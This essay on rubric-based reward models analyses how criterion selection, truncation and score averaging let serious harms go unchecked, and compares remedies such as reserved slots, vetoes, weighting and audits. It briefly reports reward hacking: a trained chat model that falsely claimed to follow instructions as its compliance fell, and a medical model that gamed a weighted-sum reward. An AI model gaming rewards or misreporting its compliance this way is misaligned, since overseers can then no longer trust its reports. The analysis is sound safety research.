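The same limit can apply when a response leaves out information. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, separates harms of *commission*, where a response recommends something inappropriate, from harms of *omission*, where it fails to recommend something appropriate. If one response gives a needed warning and the other never raises the subject, the first might score close to 1 and the second near 0.

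The relevance term can then push the harm further down the ranking. It compares each criterion only with the prompt, so a dangerous suggestion that a model added on its own doesn't raise the relevance of the criterion it breaks. The relevance figures below are the lowest and highest from the preprint's handbook example, and the gaps are invented.

| Criterion | Gap | Relevance | Score with $\gamma = 2$ |
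|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't glorify dangerous stunts | 0.80 | 0.10 | $0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00$ |
| A minor but on-topic quality | 0.50 | 0.28 | $0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06$ |

The harm ranks below a criterion with a much smaller gap. With five places available, one such criterion wouldn't exclude the harm, but five would. In the preprint's three examples, the least relevant criterion had a disadvantage of 0.30 to 0.36 compared with the most relevant one. That hardly matters for a harm with a gap of 1.8, but it can determine whether a harm with a gap of 0.80 gets a place.

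Both of the method's defences against irrelevant criteria therefore make it less likely to check for a harm that the prompt didn't invite. The "Irrelevant" answer can halve the criterion's gap, and the relevance term gives the criterion a low bonus. Neither problem arises when the prompt invites the harm. If the user asks for help with hacking, the criterion against promoting cybercrime closely matches the prompt, and its gap is close to 2 because a refusal clearly satisfies it and a set of instructions clearly breaks it.

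RAMO's result on RewardBench doesn't show whether a reward model detects a dangerous suggestion in the answer to an ordinary request, which is where the method is weakest, because the safety part of the benchmark contains only requests that a model should refuse and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Crowded out by bigger gaps

A harm can have a large gap and still go unchecked if five other criteria have larger ones. The overlapping criteria in Li and colleagues' pool make this more likely. A hostile tone would affect the scores on at least five of them: rudeness, judgemental language, politeness, calmness and respect for human dignity.

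In the drain cleaner example, suppose response A insults the user and says to buy a product from a shop, while response B cheerfully explains how to mix the two chemicals. If the gaps on the five tone criteria are between 1.2 and 1.7 and the gap on reducing risk is 1.0, the five chosen criteria will all be about tone, assuming similar relevance. The judge never checks the danger, and all five criteria favour response B, even though it could poison someone.

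This result probably requires an unusual pair of responses. Even in the Chandler example, only three of the five selected criteria were about manners, and a harm with a gap of 1.1 would still have been one of the other two.

Repetition among the criteria in the pool can also make some harms easier to detect. A racist joke in one of the handbooks could lower its ratings on criteria about racism, hatred, stereotypes, discrimination and equal treatment, giving the method five chances to detect it. Only one criterion names dangerous stunts, so detecting the swimming challenge would depend on that one and perhaps a few general ones.

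### What the selector has to predict

The selector works from the text alone, and for rare harms it may have had very few examples to learn from.

Li and colleagues based each of the 500 prompts that they generated to provoke harmful answers on a safety criterion. If they spread these prompts evenly over the pool, each criterion had five. If $k$ of the six responses to a prompt contained the harm, the number of pairs with a one-sided harm was

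$$k(6-k),$$

which is 5 when one model gives a harmful answer and never more than 9 out of 15. With one harmful answer per prompt, five prompts yield 25 useful pairs for each criterion, out of 63,000. The 3,800 or so prompts from real users would add some more, but nobody wrote those to cover particular harms.

A selector that never chose the criterion would be wrong about it on those 25 pairs, or 0.04% of the total. Training also penalizes the selector equally for missing a criterion about drowning and missing one about creativity. Training therefore does little to make the selector handle the rare case well.

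Severity doesn't affect the final choice either. If the classifier gives the criterion on dangerous stunts a 30% chance of being in the true top five and gives five others 35% each, it drops the stunt criterion. This is sensible if the goal is to get as many of the five right as possible. But a developer who wanted to avoid a serious mistake might well check a criterion that had a 30% chance of revealing one.

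### Text that nobody rated

Li and colleagues' limit of 256 tokens per response, roughly 1,000 characters of English, can cut off a harm before the judge reads it. If the swimming challenge would have come on the second page of the handbook, the judge doesn't see it. The label may be correct for the shortened response, but the reward model is then not trained on harms that appear late in a long answer.

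The limit can also remove the part that makes a response safe. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a medical answer that doesn't tell the user to call emergency services until 2,165 characters in, about twice as far as the 256-token limit would allow. If the answer were cut at that limit, it would look the same as one that never gave the advice.

### Outvoted after being selected

Selecting the right criterion doesn't guarantee the right label, because the label depends on the average over all five. Suppose the criterion on dangerous stunts favours the safe handbook by 1.0, and the other four each favour the dangerous one by 0.4. The four add up to 1.6, so the dangerous handbook's average is higher by

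$$\frac{4 \times 0.4 - 1.0}{5} = 0.12,$$

and it gets the label. The judge found the harm and rated it correctly, but that made no difference to the result.

Choosing criteria by gap makes it easier for the other criteria to outweigh a harm. In the preprint's three examples, the four largest gaps add up to 2.28, 3.44 and 5.64. If all four criteria had favoured a harmful response, they would have outweighed a harm in fifth place even if its gap were 2, the largest possible. The four could just as easily favour the safe response, and the label would then be right by a wide margin. If the criteria were chosen at random, the other four would usually have smaller gaps, so a harm would be more likely to decide the label on the rare occasions when it was drawn.

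Fixed points can cause the same problem. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) illustrates this with a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives five points for the correct filename, five for reporting an error figure, five for clear headings and one for the correct recommendation. A memo that gets the recommendation wrong can still earn 15 of the 16 points.

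*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how little an omission can lower a response's reward. The team edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward, a weighted sum of criteria, changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific medical item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

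The last two changes moved the reward no more than rewording an answer without changing its meaning, which moved it by about one point. An answer could lose its most important advice, mention one extra item, and score much higher.

The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. Answers had become four times as long, but a version with 42% shorter answers scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, so length doesn't explain the fall.

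The physicians wrote those criteria, but a language model applied them. Two other comparisons support the result. Judges from two model families, given no criteria, preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. When the team kept the wording of the criteria but stopped scoring each one separately, the model recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so adding up separate scores caused at least part of it. The rest could be due to important criteria being missing, which is Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

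Under the weighted sum, quality on the separate measure also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing. Outvoting is most dangerous when one decision matters more than everything else in the answer, as in medicine and often in safety comparisons.

### What a wrong label teaches

If the harm goes unchecked or gets outvoted, the label can record the harmful response as the better one. This mistake has a large effect on a reward model that already ranks the two responses correctly. Suppose the model scores the safe handbook 2 points above the dangerous one, which gives the safe one an 88% chance of winning. The training correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response labeled worse. That probability is 0.12 with a correct label and 0.88 with a wrong one, so the wrong label produces a correction about seven times as large.

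A few wrong labels among many correct ones do limited damage. If a share $\varepsilon$ of similar pairs has the wrong label, the lead that best fits the labels is

$$s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{harmful}} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Share of wrong labels | Lead of the safe response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | −0.8 |

If the pool has no criterion for a harm and the judge doesn't detect it through a general criterion, other criteria decide every pair in which the harm occurs. When those criteria are unrelated to the harm, about half of the labels will be wrong, and a reward model trained only on them would learn to score harmful and safe responses about equally. When harmful responses tend to be friendlier or more detailed than safe ones, more than half of the labels will be wrong, and the reward model would learn to score harmful responses higher.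 RAMO's scoring would have shifted only partway toward these outcomes, because it started from a model with earlier safety training and made only two passes over 1,000 pairs.

Reinforcement learning then passes the mistake on to the chat model. If the reward model favours friendly answers whether or not they are dangerous, the chat model can get a higher score for a cheerful drain-cleaner recipe than for a curt warning.

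## Ways to keep serious harms in the chosen set

The most direct way to catch a serious harm is to check for it on every pair, whether or not the selector predicts that the responses will differ on it. With a budget of five criteria per pair, a developer could always include two harm criteria and use the selector to choose the other three. Ratings on the other criteria can still outweigh a harm that has been caught, so the developer may also need to change how the ratings combine into a label.

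### Reserved places

Reserving two of the five places leaves three for the criteria with the largest gaps. The loss is probably small, since the reward models that Li and colleagues trained scored only a point lower with three selected criteria than with five. A developer who wants to keep five places for the largest gaps can raise the budget to seven criteria, which takes 14 ratings per pair instead of ten.

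No published experiment appears to combine reserved places with maximum-discrepancy selection, but indirect evidence suggests that mandatory requirements need protection. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small language model to write criteria for a prompt. The model sorted them into hard rules, which a response must satisfy, and principles, which it can satisfy to some degree. They then trained the model further by rewarding it whenever its criteria led a judge to score the preferred response above the rejected one.

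This second stage reduced the share of hard rules from 66.1% to 52.5% on prompts with detailed instructions, and from 48.2% to 37.8% on ordinary chat. The model dropped explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities, such as accuracy, probably because two responses often tie on a pass-or-fail rule and a tie earned no reward. Accuracy on the same prompts barely changed (from 61.0% to 62.1% and from 52.7% to 52.3%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss. Liu and Wang didn't test safety, but most safeguards are also pass-or-fail rules on which responses usually tie.

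Designers of adaptive school tests have long dealt with a similar problem. A program that always picks the most informative question might give a student only algebra questions. In 1989, G. Gage Kingsbury and Anthony Zara proposed setting a target share for each topic. After each answer, the program finds the topic furthest below its target and picks the most informative question on that topic.

Wim van der Linden's *shadow tests* are a way to plan further ahead. Before each question, the program assembles the most informative complete test that includes the questions already asked and meets every requirement. It asks the best new question from that test, returns the other unasked questions to the pool, and repeats this after each answer. If the requirements were achievable at the start, the program can't reach the last question with two of them still unmet.

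A simple quota is enough to reserve one or two places for harms. Planning ahead helps when a developer has several requirements at once, such as at least one criterion on physical danger, at least one on privacy, and no more than two on tone. In the drain-cleaner example, where five tone criteria filled the budget, a cap on tone would have made room for the criterion on reducing risk.

Topic quotas can still miss serious harms, because the program picks the most informative criterion within each topic. It could fill a safety quota with "includes a disclaimer", which many responses fail, and never choose a safeguard that one response in 740 breaks. To guarantee a check for a particular harm, the developer has to reserve a place for that criterion by name.

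The list of serious harms can easily be longer than the number of places. With 20 harm criteria and two reserved places, a random draw would check each harm on only 10% of pairs. Another option is to start with one broad question about each response, such as whether anything in it could seriously injure someone, and check the 20 specific criteria only when the answer is yes. If that happens on 5% of pairs, the average cost is

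$$2 + 0.05 \times 40 = 4 \text{ ratings per pair},$$

compared with 40 for checking all 20 every time. The saving depends on a broad question, however, and Mu and colleagues found that judges answer those less accurately than narrow ones.

### Vetoes and ordered scoring

Reserving a place for a harm criterion ensures that the harm is rated, but the other criteria can still outweigh it. A veto prevents this by letting one serious breach decide the comparison.

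Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built a veto into the instructions for their judge, a general-purpose language model. The judge reads the prompt and lists red lines for it: safety risks, instructions a response must not violate, and facts it must not get wrong. It then looks for one to five decisive differences between the responses and writes criteria based on them. Scores on ordinary criteria range from −2 to 2, but if one response crosses a red line and the other doesn't, the score is 100 or −100.

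The final result is a weighted average of these scores. With equal weights, one veto and four ordinary criteria that all favour the harmful response give

$$\frac{100 - 4 \times 2}{5} = 18.4,$$

so the safe response wins easily. More than 50 ordinary criteria at the maximum score would have to oppose the veto to reverse the result.

The veto applies only when one response crosses a red line and the other doesn't. If one handbook names a soldier's town and the other prints his full address, both may cross the red line on privacy, and the judge then uses the ordinary criteria to choose between them. The judge must also recognise the harm. A list of red lines for a public-relations handbook probably won't mention underwater swimming, although the judge has another chance to notice that harm when it compares the two texts.

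Evidence for the veto itself is thin, because Jia and colleagues didn't test the system without it. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, the system scored 95.6% with its best judge, slightly below the 96.9% of an ordinary reward model from Skywork. It scored between 81.2% and 94.8% with other judges, and the veto can't be more reliable than the judge that applies it.

Liu and Wang get a similar effect by ranking hard rules above principles. Their judge scores each hard rule 0 or 1 and each principle from 0 to 100. If a response satisfies $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $m$, its total is

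$$h + \frac{m}{101}.$$

The second term can't exceed 100/101, so it can't make up for a broken hard rule. Suppose a curt but safe answer about drain cleaner satisfies three hard rules and averages 20 on the principles, while a cheerful answer that gives a recipe for poisonous gas satisfies two and averages 100. The safe answer scores 3.20 and the other scores 2.99.

But all hard rules count equally, so a harmful response can still outrank a safe one. Suppose the user also asked for exactly three steps and fewer than 50 words. A safe answer with four steps and 60 words satisfies only the rule against dangerous instructions, while the recipe satisfies both formatting rules and scores higher. To prevent this, the formula would need a separate level for serious harms, above the other hard rules.

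Liu and Wang's treatment of missing evidence is more helpful. They count a hard rule as broken if the judge finds too little evidence that the response satisfies it. A response that omits a needed warning therefore gets a 0, and the response that includes it leads by the maximum amount. On Li and colleagues' scale, the same omission could get a middling rating, which would halve the gap.

### What a false alarm costs

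A veto also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose that in one pair out of 100, only one response is harmful, and that the judge catches 95% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In 1,000 pairs, about nine vetoes are correct and about 39 are false alarms, because far more responses are safe than harmful.

If the other criteria would have mislabelled half of the harmful pairs, the veto corrects about five labels. If false alarms fall at random, they reverse about 19 labels that would otherwise have been right. The veto is then worth having only if rewarding a harmful response is at least four times as bad as an ordinary labelling mistake. That seems safe to assume when the harm involves poisonous gas, but not when it is only a clumsy joke.

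False alarms become more common as vetoes are added. With ten vetoes whose errors are independent, the judge would flag exactly one response in about 30% of the pairs where both are safe. Many of those pairs would probably involve harmless requests that sound dangerous, where RAMO was already losing accuracy.

Developers can limit the damage from false alarms by judging each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, as Jia and colleagues do. If the two results disagree, their system records no preference, so a false alarm in only one reading can cancel a correct label but not reverse it. This doubles the number of judgments. A developer could instead have a second, stronger judge review only the pairs where a veto fires, about 48 of the 1,000 in the example.

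Some false alarms come from asking a language model to do a task that a program does better. In one comparison that Liu and Wang describe, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and response B had 13. A judge that relied on reading chose B in all six trials, while their own judge ran a short program to count the letters and chose A in all six. A program can also check for a banned word or a missing phone number, but it can't tell as easily whether a recipe is dangerous.

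Checks that a model can't pass just by claiming success also matter during training. When Liu and Wang trained a chat model with rewards from an existing judge that had no tools, the model learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It did so in 56 of 541 test answers, up from one before training, while its actual compliance fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With their own judge, at most two answers made such a claim. A veto creates the same incentive, since a model gains a lot of reward by convincing the judge that a dangerous answer is safe.

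### Weighting criteria by importance

Importance weights are a milder alternative to a veto. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) illustrate why they are needed, using a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, the correct answer, Paris, loses to a wrong answer that has a heading and a friendly closing line.

Their method asks a language model which of two criteria should count more for a particular prompt, and repeats this for every pair of criteria. It asks each question in both orders and treats the two criteria as equal if the answers disagree. The results go into a table in which $a_{ij}$ is a fixed number $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ is more important than $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it is less important, and 1 if neither is. The weights $w$ are the solution of

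$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,w_j = \lambda\, w_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. Mathematicians call this solution the principal eigenvector. It gives a criterion a high weight for beating others, especially others with high weights.

We can compare the two responses in the burning pan example using only harm, simplicity and politeness. If reducing harm is more important than the other two criteria, which are equally important, then $\alpha = 2$ gives weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Response A leads by 0.5 on harm, while B leads by 0.1 on simplicity and 0.4 on politeness. The responses tie under equal weights, but A leads by 0.125 under the new weights.

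The comparisons can be contradictory, for example if harm ranks above politeness, politeness above simplicity, and simplicity above harm. When the table is too inconsistent, the model compares every pair again after being shown its earlier answers and reasons.

The next table gives the percentage of response pairs on which each weighting picked the preferred response. The criteria and the judge's verdicts were the same for every weighting.

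| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned all at once | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

Pairwise importance beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold for each benchmark and don't mention a separate set of items for tuning, so the gains may be slightly inflated. Every value of $\alpha$ they tried from 2 upwards beat equal weights, which suggests the tuning wasn't decisive. None of the six tests measures safety.

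Weighting $K$ criteria takes $K(K-1)$ questions, which is 20 for five criteria and 9,900 for a pool of 100. The number doubles if the model has to repeat each question. Without repeats, weighting five selected criteria would take twice as many calls as rating both responses on them. The weights depend only on the prompt and the list of criteria, so a developer who compares many responses to the same prompt under the same criteria can reuse them.

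The method's definition of importance is the main problem for serious harms. The model is instructed to favour criteria tied to what the user asked for, and to prefer one criterion over another only if the prompt gives a reason. For the armed-forces handbook, the two-page limit would probably outrank the criterion on dangerous stunts, because the user mentioned pages but not stunts. The method could therefore give its lowest weights to harms the user did not ask for, which maximum-discrepancy selection is already likely to miss.

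The range of weights is also narrow, since no criterion can weigh more than $\alpha^2$ times as much as another, or four times when $\alpha = 2$. That difference is enough to put a correct answer ahead of a friendly closing line, but too small to reflect how much worse a drowning is than a dull paragraph.

### Choosing by expected loss

A developer can instead choose criteria by how much damage a check is likely to prevent. Let $p_i$ be the chance that exactly one response has the fault that criterion $i$ describes, and $L_i$ the loss if that response wins. If a check is equally likely to correct the label for every criterion, the developer should check those with the highest

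$$p_i \times L_i.$$

| Fault | Chance that only one response has it | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Style fault | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

Scoring criteria only by how likely the responses are to differ ranks the style fault 40 times higher than the harm, while scoring them by expected loss ranks the harm 12.5 times higher. Expected loss also settles the earlier question about the veto. If each harmful label has a loss of 500 and each ordinary mistake a loss of 1, correcting five harmful labels far outweighs making 19 ordinary mistakes.

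The probabilities are hard to estimate. The selector from Li and colleagues predicts whether a criterion will be in the top five, not whether a response will break it. A developer would have to train a new selector on breaches, and for a rare harm there might be only a few dozen examples. If the selector put the chance of the serious harm at 0.05% instead of 1%, the harm's expected loss would fall to 0.25 and the style fault would replace it in the chosen set. Setting a minimum probability of 0.1% for every serious harm would prevent that.

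The opposite problem arises when many criteria have high losses. Five of them could fill the budget. If each has an independent 1% chance of separating the responses, none will do so on 95% of pairs, and the label on those pairs would then depend on judge error or the tie rule. This trade-off is worthwhile if the losses are right, but a developer who finds the result absurd should reconsider the losses or reserve some places for ordinary criteria.

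Using the same losses to decide the label can let tiny errors on the harm criterion decide almost every comparison. A judge might rate two harmless responses 0.90 and 0.88 on that criterion because its ratings vary a little. Multiplied by a loss of 500, that gap of 0.02 becomes 10, while four style criteria with a loss of 1 each can contribute at most 8 in total, even on the scale from −1 to 1. One solution is to ignore gaps on high-loss criteria unless they are too large to be noise.

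Someone also has to choose the losses, which is partly a value judgment. A company might set a high loss for copyright violations because it could be sued, and a lower one for bad advice that hurts a user. Doctors can judge how dangerous a missing medical warning is, but they have no special authority on whether an insult is worse than a breach of privacy. A response can also harm people who aren't users, such as a neighbour who breathes in the gas from someone else's drain cleaner. Huang and colleagues asked the public for principles, and researchers could similarly survey people on how serious different harms are.

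The losses needn't be exact. In the example, the harm ranks above the style fault as long as its loss is above 40, so people who disagree about whether that loss should be 100 or 1,000 would still make the same choice. A scale of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 may be precise enough. The losses should be public, and they should be specific to the product because instructions that are acceptable in a chemistry course may be dangerous in an app for children.

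Expected loss has a clear rationale, but no experiments yet support using it, or the similar proposal by Chen and colleagues, to choose criteria.

### Letting the number of criteria vary

With a fixed budget of five criteria, a harm ranked sixth goes unchecked even if its gap is large. The threshold that Li and colleagues considered would avoid this, but in practice the selector would have to predict which gaps exceed it.

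This makes the number of criteria to check for each pair unpredictable, especially when criteria overlap. Suppose each of 100 criteria has a 5% chance of passing the threshold, for an average of five per pair. If they pass independently, the standard deviation is 2.2. If they come in 20 groups of five that pass or fail together, such as five criteria on tone, the standard deviation rises to 4.9. About 36% of pairs would then have no criterion above the threshold, and the developer would need another way to label them.

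The average cost can change too. As a chat model improves, its responses may become more alike, and fewer criteria will pass. Comparing it with a very different model would make more criteria pass.

A developer who has all the pairs in advance can keep the total number of ratings fixed. With 1,000 pairs and a budget of 10,000 ratings, the developer would rank every combination of pair and criterion by its predicted gap and check the top 5,000. Pairs with more differences would get more checks. This doesn't work during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps writing new responses.

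A threshold helps with harms that the selector predicts but that criteria with larger gaps would otherwise displace. It doesn't help when the selector expects a harm's gap to be small. Applying the threshold to expected loss instead of the gap would help with some of those harms, since a severe harm could pass the threshold even if its probability is small.

### Random audits

None of these methods shows how many harms still go unchecked. To estimate this, a developer can take a random sample of pairs, have the judge rate both responses on every criterion in the pool, and count the pairs where the selected criteria missed a harm found in only one response.

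If the audit covers $n$ pairs and finds no missed harms, the highest plausible rate of missed harms at 95% confidence is roughly $3/n$. This comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of finding none if the true rate is $p$, to 5% and solving for $p$.

| Pairs audited, with no missed harm | Upper limit on the rate | Ratings for a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60,000 |
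| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600,000 |

If an audit of 300 pairs finds no missed harms, the true rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 missed harms in 100,000 pairs. If the audit finds one, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6%.

An audit of 300 pairs adds proportionally less work to a larger project. Li's team needed 10,000 ratings to label 1,000 pairs, and the audit would need 60,000, six times as many. In a project that labels 100,000 pairs, the same audit would add 6% to the number of ratings. At ten seconds per rating, the audit would take people about 167 hours, or about 33 hours if they rated only 20 harm criteria instead of the whole pool.

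Finding rare harms takes a larger or more targeted sample. If the selected criteria miss a harm in one pair in 1,000, an audit of 300 pairs has a 74% chance of finding no such pairs. Auditing prompts that are likely to lead to harm would find more cases for the same money, but the measured rate of missed harms wouldn't apply to other prompts.

An audit with the original judge also repeats the judge's systematic errors. If the judge labelled the drain-cleaner recipe safe, it will probably do so again in the audit. A stronger judge or a human expert is a better choice, but the upper limit on the harm rate should still allow for harms the auditor misses. If the auditor detects only 80% of harms, finding none in 300 pairs puts the true rate below about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

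Even a perfect auditor will miss a harm that has no criterion in the pool if it rates only the listed criteria. An audit should therefore include an open-ended question, such as "Could anything in this response seriously hurt someone, including in a way that isn't on the list?" Asking this about both responses in 300 pairs adds 600 answers to the 60,000 ratings, an increase of 1%.

Some evidence suggests that open-ended comparison finds things a prepared list leaves out. When Jia and colleagues removed the step in which the judge describes the differences between the responses, the judge's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 88.9%. When the judge had to write its criteria before seeing the responses, the score was 86.2%. These figures cover all six sections of the benchmark, so they don't show how many extra harms the judge would find.

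Answers to an open-ended question are harder to count and compare than ratings, because one rater may report a mild risk that another ignores. They are mainly useful for suggesting new criteria. If a rater notices the underwater swimming challenge, the developer can write a criterion about holding one's breath underwater and check whether other responses break it. Adding that criterion to the selector's pool would take 25,200 new ratings and another round of training. If it gets a reserved place instead, the judge can start checking it on the next pair without either.
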